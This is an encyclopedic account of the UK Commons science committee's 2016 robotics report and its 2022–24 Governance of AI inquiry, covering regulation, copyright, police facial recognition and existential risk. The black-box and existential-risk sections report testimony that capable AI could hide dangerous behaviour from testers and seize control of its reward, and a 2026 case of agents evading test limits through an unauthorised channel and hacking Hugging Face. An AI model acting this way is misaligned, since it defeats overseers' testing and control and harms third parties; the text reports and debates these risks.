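# The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee and its inquiry into the governance of AI

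## The committee, its powers and its 2016 report on robotics and AI

The Science and Technology Committee is a permanent select committee of the United Kingdom's House of Commons, made up of backbench MPs from several parties who investigate science policy and publish their findings. Between October 2022 and May 2024 it ran an inquiry into the governance of artificial intelligence, asking what rules AI needs, who should enforce them and whether Parliament should pass a new law. The committee published two reports from the inquiry. The first, in 2023, set out twelve challenges for any system of AI governance. The second appeared in May 2024, two days before Parliament dissolved for a general election.

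In a 2016 report on robotics and AI, the committee concluded that it was too soon for general regulation and asked the government to set up a permanent commission instead.

### What a select committee can do

Most of the best-known select committees in the Commons are departmental, meaning each examines the spending, administration and policy of one government department. The present system dates from 1979. A committee usually has eleven members, and the parties divide the seats according to their strength in the Commons. Since 2010 the whole House has elected most of the chairs. The committees get their powers from Standing Order 152, one of the Commons' written rules of procedure.

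An inquiry begins when the members choose a subject, publish a list of questions and call for written evidence, which anyone may send. They then question invited witnesses at public hearings and publish the transcripts. After the hearings, the chair brings a draft report to a private meeting, where the members go through it paragraph by paragraph. Once they have agreed and published it, the government is expected to reply in writing within two months.

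The committee can count on little more than the government's reply. It cannot make law or compel ministers to take its advice, and the government meets its obligation by replying, even if it rejects every recommendation. Committees also depend largely on witnesses' willingness to attend. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, declined one committee's invitation. Committees do have some influence through publicity and persuasion. Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London estimated in 2011 that 30 to 40% of select committee recommendations become policy, though that is an average across many committees and many kinds of recommendation.

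### Names, remits and chairs

The committee's name and remit have changed whenever governments have reorganised their departments. In November 2007 the Commons abolished the original Science and Technology Committee and gave its work to a new Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee. After a merger ended the matching department, MPs voted on 25 June 2009 to restore the original committee. It formally returned on 1 October to examine the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser.

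In 2023 the committee became the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, to match the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It lost that name after the government closed DSIT in July 2026. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026), published on 13 September, gave 14 September as the date on which the Commons would change its standing orders. The change restored the committee's old name, the Science and Technology Committee, and an official remit covering only the Government Office for Science. By 24 September Parliament's website was using the restored name on the committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) page, which holds the evidence members took about DSIT's closure.

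The committee had the same small remit in 2016, and this did not prevent it from holding an inquiry into AI. However, it no longer has a large department to shadow. Research Agenda explained that a separate Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee now leads on the department that took over the science brief.

Nicola Blackwood (Conservative) opened the 2016 inquiry as chair of the committee and left the post that July. Tania Mathias (Conservative) finished the inquiry as interim chair. Greg Clark (Conservative) was chair from January 2020 to May 2024, apart from three months in 2022, and led the Governance of AI inquiry. Chi Onwurah (Labour) has been chair since September 2024.

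### The 2016 inquiry

The committee had been asking government departments for short statements of the evidence behind their policies. The government could not produce one on AI, so the committee opened its first AI inquiry in March 2016, as the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) explains. Its questions covered jobs and skills, whether Britain was getting the economic and social benefits of the technology, research funding, and the social, legal and ethical issues.

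They received 67 written submissions and questioned twelve witnesses at hearings on 24 May and 28 June. The witnesses included robotics and machine-learning researchers, the public research funders, Microsoft, the consultancy Deloitte, the robot maker ABB and Article 36, a campaign group concerned with weapons. Written submissions came from Google DeepMind, the Law Society and 61 primary school children, among others. Three of the MPs also visited DeepMind's London offices.

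Four organisations that work on the long-term risks and effects of new technology made a joint submission: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. They proposed a "Warnock-style" commission on AI, modelled on the inquiry into the ethics of IVF that the philosopher Mary Warnock led in the early 1980s.

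Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute also gave evidence in person. At the May hearing, Blackwood asked how close general-purpose intelligent machines were (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016). Cotton-Barratt cited surveys of AI researchers in which the average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. Nick Jennings, speaking for the Royal Society's machine learning group, had just told the MPs that it was "an extremely long way away". Cotton-Barratt argued that an event with such large consequences deserved study even if it was unlikely, and that too few people were working on how to check what a learning system would do. Cotton-Barratt added that researchers were still drawing up their agendas for making powerful systems act in line with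 human interests, a problem now usually called alignment.

Little of this long-range material got into the committee's conclusions. The members wrote mostly about systems already in use or close to it.

**Skills.** The evidence on jobs conflicted. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had estimated that 35% of British jobs were at high risk of automation within ten to twenty years. Angus Knowles-Cutler of Deloitte warned the MPs that this figure reflected only what was technically possible, not cost or public resistance. Deloitte's own modelling found that jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times as vulnerable as those paying £100,000 or more. The committee did not pick a forecast, but concluded that people would need to retrain throughout their working lives whichever proved right. It also criticised the government for failing to publish a Digital Strategy that had been due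 in January 2016.

**Safety and control.** Engineers normally test a system before release and assume that it will behave the same way afterwards. That assumption fails for systems that keep learning in use. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, said that "no clear paths exist" for checking machines whose behaviour changes over time, and David Lane of Heriot-Watt University said that traditional methods of software verification did not extend to them. Osborne said the problem arose because researchers had pursued slightly better scores on well-defined tasks and treated understanding the resulting algorithms as secondary. The committee noted some early work on the problem, including a reported project by DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch" that a system would not learn to avoid.

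To illustrate the problem of transparency, the committee used AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, partly through a move so odd that commentators assumed the program had malfunctioned. Nobody could fully explain the move, and the program could not produce an explanation. The lack of an explanation matters much more in a diagnosis or a financial decision than in a board game, and several witnesses wanted people to be able to inspect how a system had reached its answer.

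As an example of bias, the committee cited Google's photo app, which had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. The explanation offered was that a system trained mainly on photographs of white people will do worse on everyone else. The committee found it unclear how much attention developers were paying to the problem.

On accountability, the main question was who is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm. The Law Society pointed out that a drawback of leaving this to judges is that case law develops only after something has gone wrong. For driverless cars, the government proposed in July 2016 to extend compulsory motor insurance to cover periods when the car is in full control, and to let the courts apply existing law on product liability and negligence. Weapons were more contentious. Richard Moyes of Article 36 wanted a human to specify every target, while the government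 maintained that existing humanitarian law was enough. The committee set out both positions and made no recommendation.

The committee made no separate recommendation on safety, transparency, bias or accountability. It named them as matters for "ongoing monitoring" and left that work to a commission it went on to propose, so progress on them depended largely on whether the government would agree to create one.

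### Too soon to regulate

The evidence on regulation was divided. Innovate UK reported a "genuine request" from researchers and companies for a legal and ethical framework to plan around, and Mike Wilson of ABB said that standards were falling behind the technology. Two professors pointed to aviation, where people trust aircraft partly because a strict regulator oversees them. But the roboticist Rob Buckingham warned of putting "too much red tape around this at the wrong time", and techUK, the technology industry's trade body, said that over-regulation could stifle innovation and cause Britain to lose its lead.

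The members sided with the second group on timing, saying it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field". They did not argue the point at length, but reasons appear elsewhere in the report. The AI of 2016 was narrow, with each system good at one task, and the tasks ranged from driving to cancer prognosis, so a single set of rules would have had to cover very different things. Cotton-Barratt had also told them that it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions, but added that rules made for present-day systems should be able to survive "quite radical improvements" in what the systems could do.

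Waiting was risky because, as the committee had said in its introduction, policymakers tend to examine new technologies too late to have much influence on them. To keep AI under review in the meantime, the committee wanted a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would establish principles for developing and using AI, advise the government on any regulation needed to limit its progress, and run a wide public dialogue. Its members would include computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, as well as people from industry, campaign groups and the public.

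The proposal followed only part of the Warnock model. The committee asked for an inquiry but left the regulator for later, whereas Jennings had praised the model at the May hearing because a regulator, the human fertilisation authority, came after the inquiry. Jennings had contrasted this with genetically modified crops, where the public was consulted too late. The committee also set no test for when it would stop being "too soon" to regulate. AI may not have needed its own commission, since the government had already agreed to set up a Council of Data Ethics. When Matt Warman, one of the MPs, asked whether AI needed a council too, Cotton-Barratt thought the data body was "about the right level" for the time being, even though Cotton-Barratt's own institute had signed the submission calling for a commission.

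The committee's claim that Britain was "world-leading" in thinking about the implications of AI has a similar weakness. It rested largely on testimony from Cotton-Barratt, who cited the Oxford and Cambridge centres. *Written evidence submitted by Professor Huw Price (ROB0031)* named the same centres as prominent in international discussions. The claim may well have been true, but the committee relied heavily on researchers' accounts of their own field.

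The report also noted that the government had not set up the robotics leadership council that Greg Clark, then the minister for universities and science, had promised in March 2015. When the committee asked why, the business department replied that "things have moved on". Clark was by then the head of that department, and he became chair of the committee less than four years later. The members asked for the council again, along with a national robotics strategy.

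Five MPs met on 13 September 2016, with Mathias in the chair, and approved all 99 paragraphs of the report. The minutes record no vote against any paragraph. The report came out on 12 October. Google, Amazon and other companies had recently formed an industry body, the Partnership on AI. WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), a copy of the committee's press notice, quotes Mathias saying that this "does not absolve the Government of its responsibilities".

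### The reply, and the bodies that came instead

In a letter of 21 October 2016, Alan Wilson, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, told the committee's new chair, Stephen Metcalfe, that the institute would welcome the chance to lead the commission's creation, "should this recommendation be taken forward". Tech Monitor reported the letter as a big step towards a British AI ethics board. This overstated the letter's importance, since the decision belonged to the government, which had not yet replied.

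The reply came on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page, about a month after the conventional two-month deadline. Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, who led a joint project on data governance for the Royal Society (2017) and the British Academy (2017), welcomed its "signal" that ministers would draw on expertise to find the best principles and the soundest regulation. This fell short of a commission with members and a work programme, and no such commission opened at the Turing. The inquiry formally closed on 3 May 2017, when Parliament dissolved for an early election.

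The government instead commissioned a review of the AI industry from the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, an AI executive. Their report in October 2017 recommended, among other things, that the Turing become the national institute for AI as well as data science. By the middle of 2018 ministers were citing three new bodies: an AI Council, an Office for Artificial Intelligence inside government, and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The committee had asked for one body to examine the technology's social, ethical and legal effects, and the centre came closest to this, at least on ethics. But the government presented all three bodies as a means of meeting an industrial-strategy goal and making Britain a global leader in AI, according to WiredGov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018).

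The comparison with IVF reappeared in 2018, when a House of Lords committee's report, *AI in the UK*, described the fertility regulator alongside its discussion of the new data ethics centre. The government was slower to act than the Commons committee had wanted. In November 2018, two years after that committee had asked for its commission, a minister told the Lords that the AI Council had a chair but had yet to be set up, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018).

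## The twelve challenges of AI governance

The committee returned to AI on 20 October 2022, when it opened the Governance of AI inquiry under Greg Clark. Written evidence was due by 25 November, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* page. Evidence submitted on time therefore predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released five days after the deadline.

Hearings began on 25 January 2023. Clark opened the first by reading out three questions ChatGPT had suggested for such an inquiry, which were very close to the committee's own. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), on 31 August. By then it had received over 100 written submissions and questioned 24 people, including AI researchers, teachers, technology companies, representatives of musicians and actors, and the Metropolitan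 Police. ChatGPT also wrote the report's first paragraph, which the members offered as proof that the technology was everywhere but "not yet a perfect substitute" for existing ways of working.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, on 28 May 2024. The number of witnesses had risen to 33, with ministers and regulators among those added. Members had also visited Boston and Washington to meet public bodies, companies and researchers, and Brussels to meet European Union institutions.

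### The list and the committee's answers

In 2016 the committee thought it was too soon for general rules, but by 2023 it feared acting too late, as it believed governments had done with social media. It again cited the Warnock report on fertility treatment as its example of getting things right. The members admitted that the best response to AI was often not yet obvious, so they began by listing twelve challenges and asking the government how it would meet each. In 2024 they suggested their own answers, calling them a "starter for ten", a British quiz-show phrase for an opening attempt.

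| Challenge | The problem in 2023 | The provisional answer in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | AI can introduce or perpetuate biases that society finds unacceptable | Require independent testing before deployment, and make companies publish figures on bias as they do on pay gaps |
| Privacy | AI can identify people and use their information in ways the public does not want | Regulators should issue detailed guidance, and punish or ban uses that strike the wrong balance |
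| Misrepresentation | AI can fake a person's words, behaviour or character | Criminalise sexual deepfakes made without consent, and penalise platforms that are slow to remove election fakes |
| Access to data | The most powerful AI needs very large datasets, which few organisations hold | Act against abuses of market power, and consider a National Data Bank of anonymised public data |
| Access to compute | Few organisations can get the computing power that advanced AI needs | Publish the terms on which researchers and start-ups can use public supercomputers |
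| Black box | Some models cannot explain why they produce a result | Accept that some models will stay unexplainable, and concentrate on testing their outputs |
| Open source | Open code may help innovation, while private code may concentrate power but make harms easier to regulate | Keep the market diverse enough for both |
| Copyright | Some AI tools use other people's work | Agree payment for past infringements and a licensing system for future use, by compulsion if talks fail |
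| Liability | The law must settle whether developers or providers answer for harm that others do with AI | Publish guidance on existing law, and set liability in statute where appropriate |
| Employment | AI will disrupt jobs | Review the effects on skills and work, and help people retrain |
| International coordination | AI is global, so its governance must be an international undertaking | Cooperate on safety without aiming for a global regime |
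| Existential | Some people think AI is a major threat to human life | Regulate present-day effects first, and leave existential risk mainly to national security bodies |

The answers vary in quality. A minister could adopt the bias proposal almost unchanged, but telling regulators to find the right balance on privacy mostly restates the problem.

The committee avoided the hardest part of the open-source question. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had told a journalist that it would become easy to do great harm with openly available models. Creative Commons, a non-profit that promotes open licensing, wanted the ability to develop AI to be widely shared. The committee treated the question largely as one of market competition, although the Internet Watch Foundation had told it that people were generating child sexual abuse imagery mostly with open-source tools. It quoted Michelle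 Donelan, then the science secretary, suggesting that the degree of concern should depend on what a model can do, but did not base its answer on this.

The liability proposal looks stronger now than it did at the time. DeepMind argued for spreading responsibility along the supply chain, partly based on who could realistically comply. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), big developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm. Guidance on existing law would do little to stop developers from doing this.

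An obvious criticism is that the list has no order of priority. A government short of money and parliamentary time would have to choose, and some of the answers conflict. Opening health data to start-ups eases the shortage of data but makes privacy harder to protect, and licence fees for copyrighted work raise costs for the same small companies. The committee's best defence is that it called the answers "provisional illustrations" in a fast-changing field. It also hinted at a ranking by calling the black box perhaps the most far-reaching challenge and putting present harms ahead of existential risk.

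The new Labour government replied on 10 January 2025, addressing each of the report's 62 recommendations. On the challenges, it mainly pointed to work that departments and regulators were already doing, according to Tom Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon.

### Misinformation and copyright

In 2023 the committee's main worries about misrepresentation were fraud, damage to reputations and the effect on elections. By the following spring, fake clips of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, and Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, had circulated widely online. The committee wanted regulators to fine platforms that were slow to remove such material during the coming election, and to hold the platforms' senior leaders personally liable.

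Under Chi Onwurah, the committee returned to the subject after the riots that followed the murder of three girls in Southport in the summer of 2024. It published *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* on 11 July 2025. The members concluded that social media companies' business models rewarded the spread of dangerous content and that the online safety regime had "major holes", according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin. They also judged that the Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, was already out of date because it did not deal adequately with generative AI. MPs renewed their calls for reform in May 2026 and the government resisted, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026).

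The copyright dispute is about developers who copy work from the internet to train their models. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, head of the trade body UK Music, told the committee in 2023 that there was no evidence of AI companies asking for a licence. The government had just dropped a plan to let developers mine copyrighted works for any purpose. The Intellectual Property Office then brought developers and rights holders together to write a voluntary code, but they failed to agree. The committee pointed out that this deadlock suited developers, who could go on using the material for free. Its main contribution on copyright remains its May 2024 proposal for a financial settlement and a licensing system, probably with a new authority to run it.

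### Police facial recognition

The Metropolitan Police gave the committee some of its most detailed evidence on bias and privacy. For live facial recognition, the force parks a van with cameras in a place it has chosen based on intelligence. Software from NEC measures each passing face and compares it with a watchlist, typically of 8,000 or 9,000 people. If the similarity score is above a set threshold, an officer sees both pictures on a phone and decides whether to approach the person. The system immediately deletes faces that do not match.

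On 24 May 2023, Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's director of intelligence, gave the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee the figures for the year so far. The force had made six deployments, including one at the coronation of King Charles III. They had produced four correct alerts, no false ones and two arrests. In the other two cases, officers had found the right person but decided an arrest was unnecessary.

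Four alerts are too few to prove much, because a system that was wrong half the time would still get all four right about one time in sixteen. The figures also cannot show whether mistakes affect one ethnic group more than others, because there were no mistakes to compare.

The better evidence on bias came from the National Physical Laboratory, which had tested the software for the Met. Tony Mansfield, who led the work, told the members that the live system recognised about 90% of the people it was looking for, with only small differences between groups. Lowering the match threshold helps the system find more wanted people but also makes it flag more innocent ones, and at low settings it showed a bias against black people. Mansfield believed that the Met had not been using settings that low.

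The campaign group Big Brother Watch disagreed. It said the bias became statistically significant below a threshold of 0.6, and that documents it had seen showed the Met often went below that figure in 2017 and 2018, at times to 0.55. Both accounts may be right, since Chiswick's figures were for 2023. But the Met's policy suggested that the threshold could vary, and the committee's 2024 answer, independent testing before deployment, offers little protection if the police can change the setting afterwards.

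Dawn Butler, a Labour member, pressed Chiswick on who was on the watchlists. Chiswick could not provide an ethnic breakdown, because the Met deletes each list within 24 hours of a deployment and sees no policing reason to analyse it. Deleting the lists protects the people on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the lists themselves are skewed. Butler also quoted a figure that 81% of the people flagged by the technology were innocent, but Chiswick did not recognise it. By December 2023 the Met was reporting two false alerts, according to Biometric Update.

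Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor of machine learning who had also given evidence in 2016, told the committee at its first hearing that police facial recognition "should just be outlawed". When Graham Stringer, another Labour member, asked why, Osborne said only that a ban was worth considering. The committee did not propose a ban. In its 2024 answer on bias, it counted the Met's decision to commission the tests as a step forward and made no special rule for the police.

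### The black box

A model is a "black box" when people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot say why one led to the other. Contributors to the inquiry in 2023 disagreed about how acceptable this is. Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, said it was "a counsel of despair" to assume that future systems would inevitably be black boxes. Andrew Hopkins, head of the drug-discovery company Exscientia, said that its models were not black boxes and that it could trace a prediction back to the data behind it. But researchers and doctors in Birmingham said that other parts of medicine are fairly opaque too, and that explanation should not be an absolute requirement for something proven safe and effective.

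In 2024 the committee took a position closer to the Birmingham group's. It observed that public policy, like science, normally relies on being able to examine the reasons for a decision. That may be impossible with neural networks, even when their predictions are very good. An expert paper for the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul had found that researchers could not explain in terms humans can understand how general-purpose models reach their outputs. The committee did not think human supervision could be relied on either, because a supervisor might be "unequal to the power and complexity" of the model. It concluded that regulators should prioritise testing a model's outputs, while still trying to find out how the model had reached them.

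This is a sensible rule for a program that reads scans, where a hospital can compare the answers with what later happens to the patients. It also avoids banning useful systems merely because nobody can explain them. But it is hard to reconcile with one of the government's own AI principles, "appropriate transparency and explainability", and it gives little help to a person who wants to know why a computer turned down their application. The committee partly addressed this elsewhere by saying that trained people should review decisions affecting individuals, who should be able to challenge them.

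Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, had raised the more serious objection at the first hearing. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative member, suggested that if a system could not explain itself, the committee might look for repeatable behaviour instead. Cohen agreed that this could work in some settings, but told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that running tests "is not going to help much" in detecting truly catastrophic behaviour. A system much cleverer than its testers would avoid raising alarm while they could still switch it off. The comparison with medicine fails here, because a drug cannot detect that it is in a trial and change its behaviour. Cohen proposed regulating the design of the algorithms instead, in particular those that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. The committee did not address this in its answer on the black box.

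The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reports that AI agents have broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards, which gives some support to Cohen's caution about tests.

### Existential risk and a pause

Cohen also told the committee that superhuman AI "could kill everyone", and explained the danger by comparing AI training to animal training. A dog does what earns it a treat until it finds the cupboard where the treats are kept, while a bear might simply take the bag of treats. Similarly, an AI system that has learned to pursue a reward, and becomes powerful enough to seize control of it, would no longer need to please the people who trained it and would have reason to stop them from interfering. Cohen thought this danger came from long-term planning systems, not from AI that only makes predictions.

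Osborne called this bleak scenario realistic but said that existing AI was still "very far from human-level intelligence", giving the example that ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with a sticking plaster. Aaron Bell, a Conservative member, wondered whether the fear was like the earlier one that the particle accelerator at CERN would destroy the universe. Cohen replied that academics had looked closely at both fears and that only the one about AI had held up.

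In written evidence, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, and the Cambridge researcher Richard Moulange described more familiar security threats. AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, for instance, or help someone develop a new biological weapon. According to CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, their submission said that extreme risks might need regulation in advance.

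The committee relied mainly on the press for the other side. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, did not give evidence, but the 2023 report quoted her warning in *MIT Technology Review* that a focus on human-level AI "takes the oxygen out of the room" for other discussions. Her argument is about attention and does not show that Cohen was wrong. Metcalfe, who called Cohen's picture "an unrealistic scenario", did not press the argument either.

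The committee nevertheless leaned towards the sceptics. Its 2023 report said that people should not view AI as creating "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". It described AI as a tool that humans instruct and whose results they use, as with other technologies. The members were also "unconvinced that such a pause is deliverable" when they considered calls to pause some kinds of AI development, but they did not say whether a pause would be desirable. They added that AI leaders' calls for regulation deserved a hearing, though established companies sometimes use regulation to keep out competitors. They wanted faster rule-making, including a short AI bill.

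The 2024 report was more careful. It noted that the government's AI Safety Institute would test whether systems could copy themselves, deceive people or create more powerful AI. The members wrote that existential risk "may not be an immediate concern but it should not be ignored". They also judged that the government's description of the risk as "high impact but low probability" appeared accurate. That was a weak inference, because the expert paper they had just quoted said there was no consensus on how likely the worst outcomes were, and uncertainty among experts is not evidence that the probability is low.

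The 2023 description of AI as a tool that waits for instructions is badly out of date. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Onwurah raised the incident with the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September that asked whether developers were testing their models thoroughly enough before release and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Software that breaks its limits and attacks another company is plainly making some decisions of its own, though this does not prove that Cohen's worst case will happen.

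Parliament's attention has shifted from a general pause in AI development to narrower powers to stop it. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a "power to stop" among ten gaps in AI regulation. It also found that the most capable models were "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks".

The 2024 report had allowed that existential risk might become more acute, and said that governments should then discuss their response at international meetings such as the AI safety summits. It did not say who would decide that the risk had grown, or on what evidence.

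## Whether Britain needs an AI law, and what regulators can do without one

In Britain, existing regulators hold much of the legal power needed to act on the twelve challenges. Ofcom, for example, oversees broadcasting, telecoms and online safety, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees financial firms and markets. In its AI white paper, a policy paper published in March 2023, the government proposed a "sectoral approach", under which each existing regulator would deal with AI in its own field, with no single AI regulator and no general AI law.

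The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed the five principles that regulators would apply. AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable, open enough for people to understand, and fair. Someone should be accountable for each system, and people should be able to challenge its decisions and get a remedy. The government wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A model that is harmless when recommending films may be dangerous when recommending drug doses.

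A central team, at first inside government, would support the regulators. It would check whether the framework was working, assess risks across the economy, watch for new developments and gaps, support trial schemes for new products, educate businesses and the public, and keep British rules compatible with foreign ones.

The principles would have no legal force at first, so a busy regulator could ignore them. Ministers expected to add a "due regard" duty later, "when parliamentary time allows". This would require regulators to take the principles into account, although they could still decide that something else mattered more.

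Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, saw "a lot of advantages" in the approach but told the committee that the main challenge would be putting the principles into practice. The government had promised regulators initial guidance within six months but took more than ten to publish the first version.

### The 2023 argument for a bill

The committee accepted the sectoral approach as a sensible start, because new regulators take a long time to set up. Its argument for a bill was mostly about timing. The government already expected to need a due regard duty, so some legislation was likely. The King's Speech in November 2023, listing the government's planned laws for the new session of Parliament, would be the last opportunity before a general election. If ministers missed it, the committee thought a new law unlikely before late 2025, nearly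 three years after the white paper. By then the European Union's AI Act might have become the standard companies followed everywhere, which Britain would find hard to displace. The committee therefore asked for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the coming session.

The argument about timing is good, but its last step is weak. Companies may follow EU rules worldwide because the European market is large and one set of rules is cheaper to follow than several. Both reasons would apply whatever Parliament passed. A due regard duty would also have bound regulators rather than developers. It would have done little about companies that make foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks), because these companies do not fall within any one regulator's remit.

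Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave the main argument against legislating early. In July 2023 he told the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the select committees, that the government could "probably do lots of this without legislation". He wanted officials to get access to the models and test them first, and thought it too early to say which safeguards would be needed. This was a reasonable argument against detailed rules for developers, since nobody yet knew which tests would work, but a poor one against the due regard duty, because the government had already written the principles.

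The technology companies liked the white paper. Jen Gennai of Google favoured principles that supported innovation while providing guardrails. Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK said that principles that still applied as the technology changed would put Britain "in a really good place". Both companies had an obvious interest in flexible rules, but neither witness argued directly against a bill, and Google's written evidence called AI "far too important not to regulate".

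### No bill before the election

The King's Speech on 7 November 2023 contained no AI bill. The committee's list of publications shows that it wrote to Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, on 10 November, and that she wrote to Clark on 24 November. The committee published the government's response to its report on 16 November. "Rather than rushing to legislate", ministers wanted to learn about the models' capabilities and risks while they considered what framework to use.

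In December Donelan told the committee that there would be no AI bill before the election, given the time it would take to become law. She accepted that "every Government will have to legislate eventually" but did not want to get the law wrong or stifle innovation. The committee had warned in August that time was short, and the government had made the problem worse by leaving AI out of the King's Speech.

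On 6 February 2024 the government replied to the consultation on its white paper. It kept the principles non-statutory, but promised regulators a steering committee to coordinate their work and £10 million to build up their expertise. It also promised to review whether regulators' powers and remits were adequate for AI. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked for this regulatory gap analysis the previous summer, and Clark welcomed it in the committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*.

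Ministers also set conditions for a law on the most capable general-purpose models. They would legislate if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, if they could not rely on all the companies to carry out voluntary measures, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. They would also need a targeted remedy. The debate had therefore moved from the white paper's modest duty on regulators to binding rules for a few large developers. In April the *Financial Times* reported that officials were beginning to draft such legislation.

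### Whether the committee retreated in 2024

By May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was asking only that the next government "stand ready" to legislate, in case regulators, existing laws and voluntary commitments proved insufficient. It wanted ministers to say what would trigger a decision, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it. It also wanted them to report to Parliament every three months on whether AI had reached that point.

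This was a retreat from 2023, when the committee had wanted a bill within months. It now wanted one only as a fallback, and it dropped its call for a due regard duty without explaining why. The timing partly explains the change, since Parliament was about to dissolve and the members did not know which party would form the next government. They could still have asked that government for a general AI bill in its first session. They did not, though they did ask for early legislation to fill any holes the gap analysis found.

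The committee's members had serious doubts about whether the regulators could cope, but they defended Britain's right to its own approach and thought the government had been right to encourage a strong AI industry. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin overstated their criticism when it concluded, in *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, that the committee seemed to think the government's approach was "unravelling".

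The trigger was also a weak safeguard, because the committee left the government to write the test and judge whether AI had met it. Ministers who did not want a law could make the test very hard to meet, though quarterly reports would at least have let Parliament see them do so.

### What the regulators lacked

The committee judged the sectoral approach by three things: the regulators' powers, how well they coordinated, and their resources.

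Ofcom, the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office all said they were well placed to deal with AI, though few regulators would tell MPs otherwise. Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, still wanted the government to look for gaps in the regulatory system. The gap analysis was supposed to do this, but the committee pointed out that the government had promised it too late for Parliament to change any regulator's powers, whatever the analysis found.

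Coordination matters because several regulators can be responsible for the same use of AI. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans, for instance, may have to satisfy the FCA about how it treats customers and the Information Commissioner about how it handles their data, and it must also obey equality law. The four regulators already worked together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which its chief executive, Kate Jones, described as "connective tissue". The committee wanted the new steering committee to go further and give regulators direction where necessary, while respecting their independence. The committee's proposal did not explain how a body that included government representatives could direct regulators and still respect their independence.

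Ofcom was the committee's main example of the shortage of resources. It was taking on many new duties under the Online Safety Act 2023 while still working out how to respond to AI in the rest of its field. Dawes said the Treasury had capped Ofcom's budget at a flat cash amount for many years, so inflation had been reducing its real value. Ofcom would need more money if the government wanted it to do more on AI.

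Ofcom charges fees to the companies it regulates, so the immediate limit was the government's cap on Ofcom's spending. Ministers could have raised the cap without using much public money. The committee did not make this point, but it suggested that an industry levy could pay for regulators' work on AI.

The committee called the £10 million for regulators "clearly insufficient", and it was right. The government had asked 14 regulators to publish their plans for AI, and the committee pointed out that an equal share for each would be about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in the UK. But a regulator does not need to be as rich as the companies it supervises, so a better measure is what the money would buy. Each share would be about £714,000, enough to employ seven to ten specialists for a year if each cost between £70,000 and £100,000. That might transform a small regulator, but it would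 make little difference at Ofcom, and supervising AI is permanent work.

### The European and American alternatives

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as most emotion recognition in workplaces, and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment. Most uses face no new requirements. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

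The committee noted criticism that the EU's AI Act was too prescriptive and that member states might enforce it unevenly. Much of the criticism it had collected came from industry. Milward of Microsoft called the EU's proposal "a model of how not to do it", and Katherine Holden of techUK complained that its fixed list of high-risk uses would go out of date. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, worried that Europe would regulate things it no longer invented.

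US President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. The committee objected that it bound only federal bodies and otherwise relied on voluntary commitments. This contradicted the committee's own description of the order a few pages earlier, which included testing and reporting requirements for developers whose models used more than a set amount of computing power. A more serious weakness was that the next president could cancel the order, as Donald Trump did on returning to office in January 2025. Some US states have passed their own laws, including a Californian one of September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

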